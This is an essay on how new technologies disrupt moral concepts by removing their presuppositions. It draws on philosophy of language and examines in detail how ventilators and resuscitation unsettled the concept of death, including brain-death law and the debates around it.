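# When New Technology Breaks the Presuppositions of Moral Concepts

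## What a moral concept takes for granted

People apply moral concepts such as death, consent and personhood under unstated conditions that ordinarily hold. A new technology can remove one of those conditions. The concept may then give no definite answer to a question it used to settle easily, and learning more about the case may not help. Philosophers of technology use the term "conceptual disruption" for such an interruption in the normal working of a concept or group of concepts. It matters in bioethics because doctors, relatives and courts act on these concepts. For example, whether someone is dead determines whether treatment stops, whether the family inherits and whether surgeons may take the heart.

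A ventilator can keep oxygen reaching the heart of an intensive care patient whose brain has stopped functioning and will not recover. The heart doesn't need the brain in order to beat, so it keeps beating, and her skin stays warm. Is she dead? A doctor in 1900 could have answered by checking for a pulse and breath, because a person whose brain had stopped working would soon have lacked both. In this patient those signs conflict, since her heart beats on its own but she breathes only with the ventilator. People who have read every monitor can still disagree about whether she is dead, because their disagreement doesn't come from a missing measurement. Many legal systems now count such a patient as dead, but they had to decide to do so.

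The condition that failed was that breathing, heartbeat and brain function stop at nearly the same time. Philosophers call this sort of background condition a "presupposition", a term whose modern use goes back to an argument over statements about a nonexistent king of France.

### Presupposition

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, asked what to make of the sentence "the present King of France is bald" when France has no king. He took the sentence to make three claims at once: something is King of France, nothing else is, and that thing is bald. In symbols:

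∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

The first claim is false, so the whole is false. This answer also solves a puzzle Russell raised about the law of excluded middle, which says that the king must be either bald or not bald. The puzzle is that he is on neither the list of bald things nor the list of things that are not bald. On Russell's analysis, "the King of France is not bald" has two readings. It is false if it means that there is a king and he has hair, but true if it means that there is no bald King of France.

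Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, objected that a person who utters the sentence does not assert that France has a king. The speaker takes that as given and tries to say something about him. If there is no king, the speaker has said nothing true or false. Cohen's lecture notes, *Strawson* (2008), contrast presupposition with entailment. When B is false, A is false if it entails B, but neither true nor false if it presupposes B. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) says that one sentence presupposes another if and only if the second is true whenever the first is true or false. Negation is a quick way to tell the two relations apart. "He sold his car" entails that the car changed hands and "he didn't sell his car" does not, but both presuppose that he had a car.

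Cohen regards truth-value gaps as the key weakness of Strawson's view, since Strawson needs to explain how a meaningful sentence can be neither true nor false, and his best cases rely on words like "present", whose reference changes with the occasion. Russell replied that if he had written "in 1905" instead of "present", Strawson's argument would have collapsed. Strawson himself later retreated somewhat, allowing in *Identifying reference and truth-values* (1964) that "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming-pool" is false if there is no pool. Stephen Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* discusses a similar case that Strawson had noticed. "The King of France is behind that door" strikes most people as false, and anyone can check by opening the door. So a failed presupposition leaves a question without an answer only when nothing else settles it, and this qualification matters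 a good deal for "dead".

Words can carry presuppositions, just as sentences can. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "bachelor" as an example. Calling Julius a bachelor presupposes that he is a grown man, and so, usually, does saying that he is not a bachelor. If he is not a grown man, the question of whether he is a bachelor does not arise. The same entry describes Robert Stalnaker's rival account, on which people, rather than words or sentences, presuppose things. On this account, people presuppose something when they expect everyone in the conversation to accept it already.

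Here, a presupposition of a moral concept is a condition that must hold for people to get a definite answer when they apply the concept, and that they take for granted. Both parts are necessary. If a racing rulebook has a clause about dead heats, its users do not take a single winner for granted, and the rules still settle the result when there is a dead heat. People who talk about bachelors take it for granted that the sun will rise, but this is not a presupposition of "bachelor" because the concept does not depend on it.

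### Open texture and cluster concepts

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the importance of a concept often depends on facts of nature that people rarely mention because they are so general. His example, in section 142, is a shopkeeper weighing cheese to set its price. If pieces of cheese often swelled or shrank without any visible cause, weighing them would become pointless.

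The balance would still show a weight, but the shopkeeper would have no reason to charge by it, since the cheese might shrink to half its size before the customer got home. Removing a background condition can therefore do damage even when we still get an answer, because the answer may no longer serve the purpose people wanted it for. Frequency also matters, because Wittgenstein was concerned with exceptions that become as common as the rule, not with a single shrinking lump. Ventilators made it possible to sustain patients with a heartbeat and no brain function, and intensive care units then saw such patients regularly.

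In 1945 Friedrich Waismann, who had access to Wittgenstein's drafts, gave the name "open texture" to a related phenomenon, the fact that no definition of an empirical concept covers every possible case. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define it more exactly. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or that someone can revive from death. It is unclear whether such an animal would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He also imagined a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation.

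Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it more precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, the figure Shapiro and Roberts use. Nobody can remove open texture in advance this way, because nobody can foresee what kinds of unusual cases will arise.

An opposing view, which comes mainly from Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, holds that a word like "gold" picks out whatever shares the underlying nature of the ordinary samples, so chemists will settle the case of the strange metal by finding out what it is. Shapiro and Roberts leave the metaphysics open but point out that people classify for different purposes, as when cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges. "Dead" is hard to place because biologists may discover a good deal about where organisms end, but families, courts and surgeons use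 the word for purposes that biologists did not set.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), makes a different complaint, that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The case of the ventilated patient shows why the separation matters. A doctor may doubt whether the patient's brain has stopped for good, and another test may remove that doubt. But even after all the tests, it can remain unsettled whether the word "dead" applies to her.

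Open texture alone can't be enough to break a concept, or hardly any would work. A passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* shows that Waismann thought it characteristic of most empirical concepts, though not all. Shapiro and Roberts address this by distinguishing precision from clarity. A precise term has a fixed application in every conceivable situation, and there may be very few such terms outside mathematics. A clear term has a fixed application in the situations where people actually use it, which is all they need to understand each other. People can therefore use "cat" clearly without deciding whether it applies to a gigantic one. A technology causes problems for a concept when it turns a remote case into one that people ordinarily face.

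Cluster concepts are especially vulnerable to this, because people apply them based on several features that normally occur together. Shapiro and Roberts use the example of "mother", taken from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Usually the same woman produces the egg, carries the foetus and rears the child. Adoptive mothers and stepmothers were long-standing exceptions in who reared the child, and had their own names. But the woman who produced the egg was always the one who carried the foetus, until doctors could transfer an embryo from one woman's egg into another woman's womb.

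A concept with n yes-or-no features faces 2ⁿ possible combinations, so three features make eight. If the features always go together, people only ever meet two of the eight, all present and all absent. They need to settle how to use the concept only in those two cases, and the other six could surprise them. Skill with the ordinary cases does not show which feature people's usage depended on, because in those cases it made no difference.

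Blackburn concludes that it is fruitless to ask which woman is the "real" mother, which goes a little too far. A doctor taking a family history of breast cancer needs to know about the woman who produced the egg, and can easily ask about her. The question is fruitless only when someone asks it with no particular purpose, or with several purposes that pick out different women. Shapiro and Roberts claim only that failed presuppositions explain some instances of open texture.

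### Principles that can be false

Much of the current vocabulary for these problems comes from the chapter *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster and colleagues, 2023). They sort disruptions into gaps, where people lack a concept for something new; overlaps, where more than one concept seems to fit and people are unsure which to use; and misalignments, where a concept applies easily but fails to express the values its users would endorse on reflection. Two of the group have since rebuilt part of this typology on a theory of what makes a concept the concept it is.

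On their theory, every concept has constitutive principles, claims built into it that its users expect one another to presuppose. A claim is a constitutive principle of a concept if and only if denying it gives hearers some reason to think that the speaker means something else by the word. For example, someone who sincerely says that dogs are not animals gives hearers such a reason. The reason is not conclusive, because the speaker may mean what everyone else means by "dog" but hold an odd belief about dogs.

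Older philosophers would have called "dogs are animals" an analytic truth, true in virtue of meaning. Constitutive principles differ in that competent users need not believe them, and they can be false even though they help to define a word. Their special status consists only in the fact that users presuppose them, and people can presuppose falsehoods. Even stipulating a principle does not guarantee that it holds. The standard example in logic is "tonk", an invented connective with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Together, the rules allow any sentence to be inferred from any other, so no meaning for "tonk" could make both of them valid.

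A concept can also rest on a false principle for centuries without causing harm. Before 1905, people presupposed that two events either happen at the same time or do not, regardless of who is observing. Einstein showed that whether they do depends on the frame of reference. Cooks and train drivers still use the old concept of simultaneity without trouble.

The ventilated patient is a case where the harm arrived. Suppose, simplifying the history, that users of "dead" in the 1920s accepted two principles:

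1. Anyone who has permanently stopped breathing unaided is dead.
2. Anyone whose heart is beating is not dead.

Together, these two principles imply that nobody whose heart is beating has permanently stopped breathing unaided. This is the presupposition. It is a physiological claim, not part of the meaning of "dead", and it used to be true except during the few minutes a heart can keep beating after breathing stops. While it held, the two principles almost never applied to the same patient, so nobody had to choose between them. Mechanical ventilation made it false, and one principle then implied that a patient was dead while the other implied that the same patient was alive.

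The iron lung complicates this story. From the late 1920s it kept polio patients breathing, including some who never breathed unaided again. They too had beating hearts, so the presupposition had already failed. Nobody called them dead, because they were awake and talking. The trouble came with patients who showed no other sign that settled whether they were alive.

### Gaps, conflicts and uncertainty

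The paper defines a conceptual conflict as a known fact that is inconsistent with the constitutive principles of one or more concepts. It uses "conflict" rather than "overlap" because overlap is usually harmless. A brown dog, for example, falls under both "brown" and "dog". But "alive" and "dead" exclude each other, so a patient who seems to satisfy both is a problem.

Astronomers had presupposed that planets are few, but around the year 2000 their telescopes found many bodies resembling Pluto that met the definition of a planet at the time. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, and Pluto became a "dwarf planet".

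A conceptual gap is a new phenomenon to which no existing concept properly applies with the precision needed. When astronomers in the early 1990s discussed planet-like objects around other stars, the definition of "planet" required an orbit around the sun. "Physical object in orbit" applied to the new objects but didn't distinguish them from comets, so astronomers used a new word, "exoplanet". How much precision people need depends on what they are trying to do.

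One technology can cause a conflict and then a gap. Some writers had classed the ventilator as a case of overlap and others as a gap, and on the revised account both were partly right. The ventilator first caused a conflict over "dead". After experts moved the criterion for death to the brain, they still needed a name for patients who met it while their hearts were beating, and "brain death" filled that gap.

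One community's moral concepts may presuppose things that another community has never assumed. Hopster and colleagues observe that legal rights for rivers upset traditional Western ideas of legal personhood, but seem much less disruptive to a Māori conceptual scheme that already gives weight to relationships between people and their environment.

Earlier definitions tied disruption to uncertainty about how to classify things. Under the revised account, disruption can occur without such uncertainty, as it did with exoplanets. Everyone agreed that the new objects were not planets as then defined, or moons or comets, and people knew that they had no word for them.

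Uncertainty about whether a concept applies is not sufficient either. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light, and for a while nobody knew whether "faster than light" applied to them. A badly attached fibre-optic cable had caused the result. The physicists had been unsure about a measurement, and there was nothing wrong with their concepts.

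The neutrino case is convincing. The exoplanet case is weaker, because it depends on counting every newly discovered species or material as a disruption, and coining a word for a new thing looks a lot like normal language use. Still, the practical lesson holds for moral concepts. To find out whether a concept has broken, one has to check whether the conditions it presupposes still hold, since competent people may hesitate because of a faulty instrument or be confident because they have not noticed that a condition no longer holds.

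People who find a broken concept can wait for usage to drift, or they can decide what to do about it. Conceptual engineering is the assessment and deliberate revision, replacement or introduction of concepts. The astronomers' vote is a small example, since it revised one concept and introduced another. As a branch of philosophy, conceptual engineering also covers how to get people to use new concepts, according to Hopster and colleagues. Strawson objected to the work of an early practitioner, Rudolf Carnap, on the grounds that replacing a concept changes the subject. A common reply is that the subject stays the same if the new concept serves the same function as the old one. That reply is harder to apply to "dead", because the word served several functions.

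### Three presuppositions in bioethics

The concept "dead" presupposes that certain features go together. Heartbeat, breathing and brain function fail within minutes of one another, so it makes no difference which one a doctor checks or a family has in mind.

Promises, debts, marriages and punishments presuppose that persons are unique, so that at any time at most one living being is the person who made a given promise. People accept that whoever carries on Anna's life, with her memories and character, is Anna, and that Anna is one person. These two principles are compatible as long as there is only one candidate. A process that copied Anna would produce two candidates, each of whom remembered making the promise. No such process exists, so for now this case is closer to an imagined one like Waismann's cat than to a real one like the patient on the ventilator.

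Consent to treatment presupposes that the treatment won't change the wishes behind the patient's agreement. Removing a patient's appendix doesn't change the wishes that led her to agree to the surgery, so she can judge the result by them. Deep brain stimulation, which treats patients with electrical current from electrodes in the brain, may change those wishes. If it does, a doctor who asks the patient whether to leave the current on may get one answer while it is flowing and a different answer once it has stopped.

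## Death after the ventilator

Before the 1950s, the failure of one vital organ soon caused the others to fail. The brainstem drives the muscles of breathing, so when it fails, breathing stops and the heart, deprived of oxygen, stops within minutes. When the heart fails first, the brain loses its blood supply and dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, the traditional test for death (no response, no breathing and no pulse) relied on this link.

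### How the signs came apart

A severe head injury or a bleed can make the brain swell. The skull can't expand, so the pressure inside it rises and reduces blood flow to the brain. Cells short of blood leak fluid, which adds to the swelling, and the cycle can continue until almost no blood reaches the brain. The patient then stops breathing on her own. But if a ventilator is already pushing air into her lungs, her blood still picks up oxygen, and her heart, which has its own pacemaker, keeps beating.

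*A New Defense of Brain Death* (McGee, Gardiner and Jansen, 2023) follows the US President's Council on Bioethics in dividing breathing into four parts: the drive to breathe, the movement of the chest, the passage of gases between lungs and blood, and the use of oxygen by the cells. A ventilator takes over only the movement of the chest. A brain-dead patient has lost the drive to breathe, but her lungs still exchange gases and her cells still use oxygen. Someone paralysed by an injury high in the neck still has the drive, and can feel desperate for air, but the signal doesn't reach the diaphragm.

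Consciousness, too, no longer always accompanied the other signs of life. Patients in a vegetative state have lost awareness, as far as anyone can tell, but enough of the brainstem works for them to breathe unaided and to sleep and wake. Doctors have also kept a person conscious after the heart had permanently stopped, using extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood and circulates it.

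| Patient | Breathes unaided | Heart beats | Brainstem works | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed from high in the neck, on a ventilator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a vegetative state | Yes | Yes | At least partly | Awake at times, no sign of awareness |
| Heart stopped for good, conscious on ECMO | Varies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brain-dead, on a ventilator | No | Yes | No | No |

No legal system counts a patient in a vegetative state as dead, though many philosophers would. The table has no column for bodily integration, in which the organs work together to keep the whole body going, because people disagree about whether brain-dead patients have it, and this became the main dispute.

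### From coma dépassé to a statute

In 1959 two French doctors, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described ventilated patients in this condition and called it *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma". In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. To meet it, a patient had to have no brainstem reflexes, no unaided breathing and a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity).

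*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) argues that the committee's main reasons were practical. Caring for these patients burdened families and cost hospitals money, and doctors had no agreed way to take a living patient in a coma off a ventilator. The Quinlan case, which established that a surrogate could stop life-sustaining treatment, came only in 1976. But if the patient was already dead, nobody had a duty to keep ventilating her. Surgeons could also take her heart without breaking the dead donor rule, which allows vital organs to be taken only from the dead and forbids causing death by taking them.

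An American court soon had to decide whether such a patient was dead. In May 1968 surgeons under Richard Lower at the Medical College of Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall and had arrived at the hospital about twenty hours earlier. His family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was dead before they operated. This was the first time the loss of brain function counted as a legal definition of death in the United States.

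Kansas passed the first statute on brain death in 1970, at the request of a university transplant programme. It gave two alternative definitions of death, one based on the heart and lungs and one on the brain, and it mentioned transplantation. Critics complained that it seemed to create two kinds of death and to invite a separate standard for organ donors. In 1972 Alexander Capron and Leon Kass proposed that doctors should use the brain standard only when artificial support made the heart and lung signs unusable. The American Bar Association's 1975 definition left out the heart and lungs, although doctors diagnosed most deaths by them and still do. By 1980 state laws differed enough that the same patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

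The Uniform Determination of Death Act (1980), a model law for the states, ended most of that. Under the act, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if there is "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must apply these standards following accepted medical practice. The act is now law in thirty-seven states, and the rest also recognise brain death in some form.

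Its drafters took a middle position by choosing the loss of all brain function as the standard. Some opponents of brain death would have required the physical destruction of the whole brain, which would have left the idea with no practical use. The philosopher Robert Veatch held that permanent loss of consciousness was enough, even in someone who could breathe. The drafters avoided explaining why the loss of all brain function and a stopped heart both amount to death.

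The neurologist James Bernat, with Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, thought this a mistake. Their rival statute rested on the claim that all death is brain death, and it treated a stopped heart as evidence that the brain had stopped too. They wrote that a standard "must be adequate in all cases, not merely the overwhelming number". Read literally, the act could classify a conscious, talking patient on ECMO as dead if her heart and lungs had both failed for good, unless circulation by machine counts as her own. Their statute would clearly count her as alive, because her brain still works.

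### Testing the staged account

The staged account of the ventilator begins with a conflict over the word "dead", followed by a redefinition of death as a lack of brain activity, and then a gap that the term "brain death" filled. The philosophers who proposed this account offer it as a simplified history, and it is fair to ask how much of it matches the historical record.

The usual signs of death did conflict, which is why doctors could speak of "heart-beating cadavers". The order of the later stages is wrong, however. Doctors noticed the gap as soon as they had such patients to describe. Mollaret and Goulon had a name for these patients in 1959, nine years before the Harvard committee proposed to redefine death to include them.

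The act added a brain standard for death alongside the heart and lung standard rather than replacing it. In Clinton's history, the Bar Association's 1975 proposal comes closest to the redefinition in the staged account, but some of the states that adopted it had to add the heart and lung standard back.

People at the time also disagreed about whether the concept of death had changed at all. Beecher thought that only "a very bold man" would try to define death, and that his committee had merely changed the criteria for declaring it. Capron and Kass similarly separated the basic concept of death from general physiological standards, operational criteria and particular tests, and advised legislatures to settle only the general standards. But it is hard to accept that only the criteria changed in 1968. If someone in 1920 had called a warm body with a steady heartbeat dead, hearers would have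 had good reason to think that the speaker meant something else by the word. The committee therefore dropped a constitutive principle of "dead".

The staged account also explains little about why anyone acted. People can tolerate a conflict between criteria for a long time if nothing depends on resolving it. Here, hospitals needed the beds, surgeons needed hearts, and a doctor who guessed wrong risked a homicide charge.

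### The brain as integrator

A shortage of beds is a reason to want these patients to be dead, not a reason to think that they are. The President's Commission, a federal advisory body whose 1981 report supported the act, offered a biological reason:

1. An organism is alive only while its parts work together as a whole.
2. The brain is what makes them work together.
3. So an organism whose entire brain has irreversibly stopped working is dead.

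On this view, the ventilator masks a death that has already happened. The brain regulates breathing, blood pressure, temperature and hormones, and without it the body is a set of organs that still work. This explains why a kidney that survives in a transplant box doesn't keep its donor alive. It also fits most people's judgment that a person would not survive beheading, even if surgeons could keep the headless body going with machines. Defenders of the brain standard regard brain death as a kind of decapitation inside the skull.

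Doctors can check one consequence of the argument. If the brain keeps the body working as a whole, a body without a working brain should fail quickly, however good the care. Defenders expected the body to fail within days, and in the early years it usually did.

### Shewmon's long survivors

Alan Shewmon, a paediatric neurologist in Los Angeles, tested this. He had once accepted that brain death was death, but he changed his mind and defended the change in his essay *Recovery from "Brain Death"*. In 1998 he published a search of more than 12,200 sources for patients formally diagnosed with brain death whose bodies had survived for at least a week. He found about 175, and 56 of them had records detailed enough to analyse.

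At first, the number of survivors halved every two to three months. The decline slowed greatly after a year, and one patient had survived more than fourteen years. Younger patients survived longer, as did those whose original damage was limited to the brain rather than spread across several organs. Unstable circulation often stabilized over time, and some patients went home on ventilators. All the patients had the same diagnosis, so the loss of the brain can't explain why some bodies collapsed early and others didn't. Shewmon concluded that the early collapses came mostly from damage elsewhere in the body.

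These bodies digested food, cleared waste, healed wounds, fought infections and showed hormonal stress responses to surgery. A few grew or matured sexually. *Healthy Baby Delivery After 100 Days of Somatic Support* describes a 26-year-old woman who became brain-dead at 18 weeks pregnant. Doctors supported her body for 100 days and delivered a healthy child. Fewer than 40 such attempts appear in the literature, with 28 live births. Shewmon's explanation is that the organs integrate themselves through the blood and other channels, and that the brain improves on this existing integration.

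Shewmon's data can't show how often a brain-dead body would survive for months, because he looked only for survivors, and doctors normally stop the ventilator or remove organs soon after the diagnosis. That practice has led critics to call brain death a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their criticism prompted a newer meta-analysis, *Taking the pulse of brain death* (Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues, 2024), which Bernat co-wrote. But Shewmon's argument didn't depend on how often such survival occurs. If the brain is what makes the organs work together, no body should stay integrated without one, and a few sound counterexamples are enough to refute that. The more serious worry is that his cases may not have been sound, since he accepted any in which doctors had either described standard criteria or made a formal diagnosis.

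Some defenders reply that wound healing, digestion and the rest are not truly integrative. They would need to explain which functions do count, without choosing them because brain-dead patients lack them. In 2008, the President's Council on Bioethics admitted that integration can persist and proposed instead that a living organism does "vital work", meaning that it is open to its surroundings, acts on them to get what it needs, and feels a need to do so. Unaided breathing and consciousness are signs of this work, and brain-dead patients have neither.

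Critics called the new theory ad hoc, and the history partly supports them. The Harvard committee's reasons in 1968 were mainly practical. Beecher wrote in 1970 that death should be located at the site of consciousness. The commission relied on integration in 1981, and the council on vital work in 2008. Throughout, roughly the same kinds of patients counted as dead. People often find the right justification for a good rule late, but the history would look the same if they had fixed the conclusion in advance.

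### Jahi McMath

In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family rejected the diagnosis and took her to New Jersey, where the law bars a declaration of brain death that would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Her heart kept beating there until June 2018, when she was declared dead again on circulatory grounds, so she has two dates of death.

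Shewmon examined McMath and studied her medical records and many videos of her. According to *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath*, he believes that before her heart stopped, she no longer met the criteria for brain death and was minimally conscious, meaning she had slight, intermittent awareness.

If Shewmon is right, either the doctors in Oakland made a mistake or the standard tests can miss a brain that is capable of some recovery. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) reports that the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope takes the second view, that the doctors followed the guidelines properly but the guidelines were not good enough. Either way, the error was in detection, as with the badly attached cable in the neutrino experiment, and better tests would help. If Shewmon is wrong, McMath's body survived for more than four years without a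 functioning brain, and no test would settle whether she was alive in that time. Critics of brain death can use the case against the tests or against the integration argument, but they can't consistently use it against both.

### Discovery or decision

Michael Nair-Collins, Franklin Miller and Robert Truog argue that evidence like Shewmon's shows that brain-dead patients are biologically alive. Nair-Collins holds that biological death is something we discover rather than stipulate. A living body keeps its internal conditions stable and resists the drift towards disorder, and a brain-dead patient's body does this, sometimes for years.

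These critics also dispute the idea that the ventilator produces the signs of life. If someone connects a ventilator to a corpse, the chest will move but the heart won't start. Heart muscle works only in fluid with the right salts, acidity and nutrients. The patient's kidneys, liver, gut and glands maintain that fluid, so the heart needs the liver as much as it needs the ventilator. Nair-Collins adds that redefining death after the evidence has gone against brain death protects a belief from refutation.

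McGee and colleagues accept Shewmon's evidence and give up the integration argument, but they reply that the critics are also choosing a definition. There may be a moment when decay irreversibly overcomes the processes resisting it, but they argue that no further fact makes this the moment of death rather than, for example, the moment the last cell dies. On their account, brain-dead patients were neither alive nor dead under the old concept, and the law then stretched "dead" to include them.

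They compare this with blindsight, a condition in which patients sincerely say that they can't see but score about 90% when doctors test them with objects placed in front of them. These patients are blind if judged by what they report but not if judged by their scores, and further testing won't settle the question. If a benefits office needed an answer, someone would have to decide which criterion should prevail, because the question has no true answer until then.

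McGee and colleagues extend "dead" rather than "alive" because of the importance of consciousness. Most people would accept a new liver or heart, but someone offered a new brain would wonder who would wake up. They also tried to show that losing unaided breathing matters in its own right, but report that they couldn't. Machines can take over the mechanical parts of breathing, and the part that nothing replaces, the felt need for air, is itself a simple form of consciousness.

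This also weakens McGee and colleagues' reply to Miller and Truog, who had asked why losing consciousness and unaided breathing together should amount to death when losing either one alone does not. McGee and colleagues answered that doctors often require a combination, as with sepsis, which they diagnose only when a patient has both an infection and failing organs. But if breathing matters only as part of consciousness or as a sign of it, death depends on the loss of consciousness alone, and the comparison with sepsis no longer fits.

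They also concede that there are equally reasonable grounds for not stretching the concept. That makes brain death a defensible choice rather than a biological finding, a much weaker claim than the commission made in 1981. The critics have the stronger argument about physiology. A body that can carry a pregnancy for 100 days has much of what people mean by "alive" when they talk about animals, and the criteria were probably not as evenly balanced as in blindsight. But the critics have not shown that people who used the word "dead" before the ventilator meant it only biologically. A widow in 1950 who said that her husband was dead also meant that he would never wake, and nothing had yet forced her to separate that from his biological death.

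### Replacing what the brain did

In *The Demise of Brain Death* (2022), Meier argues that if people accept that a patient with some other condition remains a unified organism when a function is missing or a machine performs it, they should accept the same in brain death. The person with the high neck injury depends on a ventilator, and everyone counts her as alive. Some patients don't produce vasopressin and take it as a drug to stop their kidneys from losing too much water. So a brain-dead patient's need for a ventilator and vasopressin can't be what makes her dead.

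The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that integration depends on the vital functions being performed, whether by the brain or by something else. The loss of brain function would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for death. Before ventilators, people could define death by an organ or by what the organ did and get the same answer. Ventilators allowed the function to continue without the organ, and every improvement in life support makes the function less dependent on the organ.

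Meier's argument needs care in moving from single functions to all of them together. A company can lose any one of its employees and carry on, but it can't lose them all. Someone might likewise survive losing any one brain function but not all of them. This objection applies only to functions that nothing replaces, most obviously consciousness, because the patient still benefits from functions that a machine or a drug has taken over. So Meier's argument seriously weakens the integration argument but does much less damage to a definition of death based on consciousness.

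Defenders of the brain-based criterion of death have two further replies. The first is that machines may keep the organs working together, but only the brain makes the result the same organism as before. The second is that self-integration comes in degrees, and a body that depends on medical care beyond some threshold is no longer alive. But a conscious patient who needs a ventilator, dialysis and several drugs must still count as alive, and it is hard to see how to set a threshold that ensures this without appealing to consciousness.

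### All functions of the entire brain

The act was written when integration was the official reason for the brain standard. By that reasoning every regulating function counts, so the law requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain". Doctors have never tested for the loss of all functions. They look for responses to pain and for brainstem reflexes, then disconnect the ventilator and let carbon dioxide build up in the blood to see whether the patient tries to breathe.

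None of these tests examines the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that controls the release of vasopressin. Some of the arteries that feed it run outside the tough membrane around the brain, where the rising pressure doesn't close them, so it can keep working after the rest of the brain has failed. Estimates of how many patients diagnosed with brain death keep some hypothalamic function range from 9% to 90%, according to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, so it is unclear whether this is rare or common.

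In 2019, the American Academy of Neurology took the position that doctors could declare death despite neuroendocrine function (the brain's control of hormones), and acknowledged that this did not meet the legal definition. The 2023 guideline still allows this but omits the acknowledgement. Its standard is the loss of function of "the brain as a whole", which differs from the loss of all functions of the entire brain. It also replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", a change that matters more for patients whose hearts have stopped.

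Several writers have tried to reconcile the guideline with the law. Bernat reads "all functions" as all clinical or critical functions. Others classify hormone release as mere "activity", a word the President's Commission used for cells that still work but contribute nothing organised to the body. The word poorly describes vasopressin control, which adjusts the water balance of the whole body. *Complexity of defining death* gives a simpler answer, that some remaining control of sodium is compatible with the reasons for the neurological standard. British doctors avoid the difficulty because their standard concerns the brainstem and the capacities for consciousness and breathing that depend on it.

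Fitzsimmons and colleagues think that hospitals should obey the law as written and consider adding tests of the hypothalamus. In their view, doctors who follow the guideline are declaring living people dead. They are right that a professional society can't amend a statute, but calling these cases "false positives" is correct only if the statute's wording describes death correctly. If a new test showed that a patient's brain still released vasopressin, her doctors would know that she didn't meet the act's second standard, but few relatives would conclude that she was alive. The finding hardly matters on a consciousness-based view of death, though it matters a great deal on the integration view, which the President's Council had stopped defending by 2008.

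Doctors make ordinary mistakes too. In one simulation for trainees in neurology and critical care, only 43.8% noticed the mannequin breathing during the breathing test. In a survey of physicians at academic hospitals, only a quarter reported examining patients as the guidelines require. Training can reduce these errors, but a doctor who does everything correctly will still face the mismatch between the guideline and the act.

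### The failed revision

In 2020 the Uniform Law Commission, which had published the act, began trying to revise it. Clinton describes three pressures for change. Physicians couldn't reliably test for all brain functions, better resuscitation had made "irreversible" harder to apply, and more families were challenging brain death in court.

The proposals differed. One group wanted the law to match the guideline and allow for hormone control. Another wanted to define death as the permanent loss, through brain injury, of brainstem reflexes and the capacities for consciousness and unaided breathing. The American College of Physicians preferred to keep the legal definition and improve the tests, and some doctors wanted to abandon brain death altogether. The commission drafted a model law that included the neurologists' guidelines, but physicians, ethicists and lawyers objected to it for various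 reasons. In 2023 the commission paused the work indefinitely for lack of consensus. Its drafting committee said it would "continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent", meaning principles that people could share without agreeing on what death is.

The original act had relied on principles of that sort. Its drafters obtained nearly uniform laws by not addressing the philosophical question, and the compromise lasted for decades because almost everyone accepted the same practice, though for different reasons. Once the guideline and the statute diverged, legislators had to know which brain functions mattered, and the answer depended on why one accepted the practice. Clinton concludes that a successful revision will need a firmer philosophical commitment, much as Bernat urged in the 1980s. Such a commitment would make the law clearer, but the commission stopped because its participants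 couldn't agree on one, and a statute that stated one openly would be harder to pass than the draft that failed.

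## Restarting circulation after death has been declared

Doctors still diagnose most deaths by the heart and lungs, and this use of "dead" also presupposes that circulation will not return once it has stopped. For most of history, nobody had to say whether this meant that it could not return or only that it would not, because no one knew how to restart a heart that had been still for several minutes. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), defibrillators and ECMO made the distinction matter. According to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, death in advanced health systems can occur only after doctors stop CPR and ECMO or decide not to provide them.

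### Irreversible and permanent

Bernat proposed separate words for the two conditions. In the definitions that *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* takes from him, a loss of function is irreversible if no known technology can restore the function. It is permanent if the function will not return by itself and doctors will not restore it, because they have decided not to try. Let S mean that the function will return by itself, R that known technology could restore it, and A that someone will successfully use that technology. Then:

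irreversible = ¬S ∧ ¬R

permanent = ¬S ∧ ¬(R ∧ A)

Every irreversible loss is therefore permanent, but a loss can be permanent without being irreversible if doctors could restore the function and will not.

Suppose that two men's hearts stopped five minutes ago and their bodies are in the same condition. One has refused resuscitation. A team with a defibrillator is running towards the other and will revive him. Neither man's loss of circulation is irreversible, but only the first man's is permanent. This difference depends on what other people will do, which a doctor at the bedside can usually judge only from what they intend.

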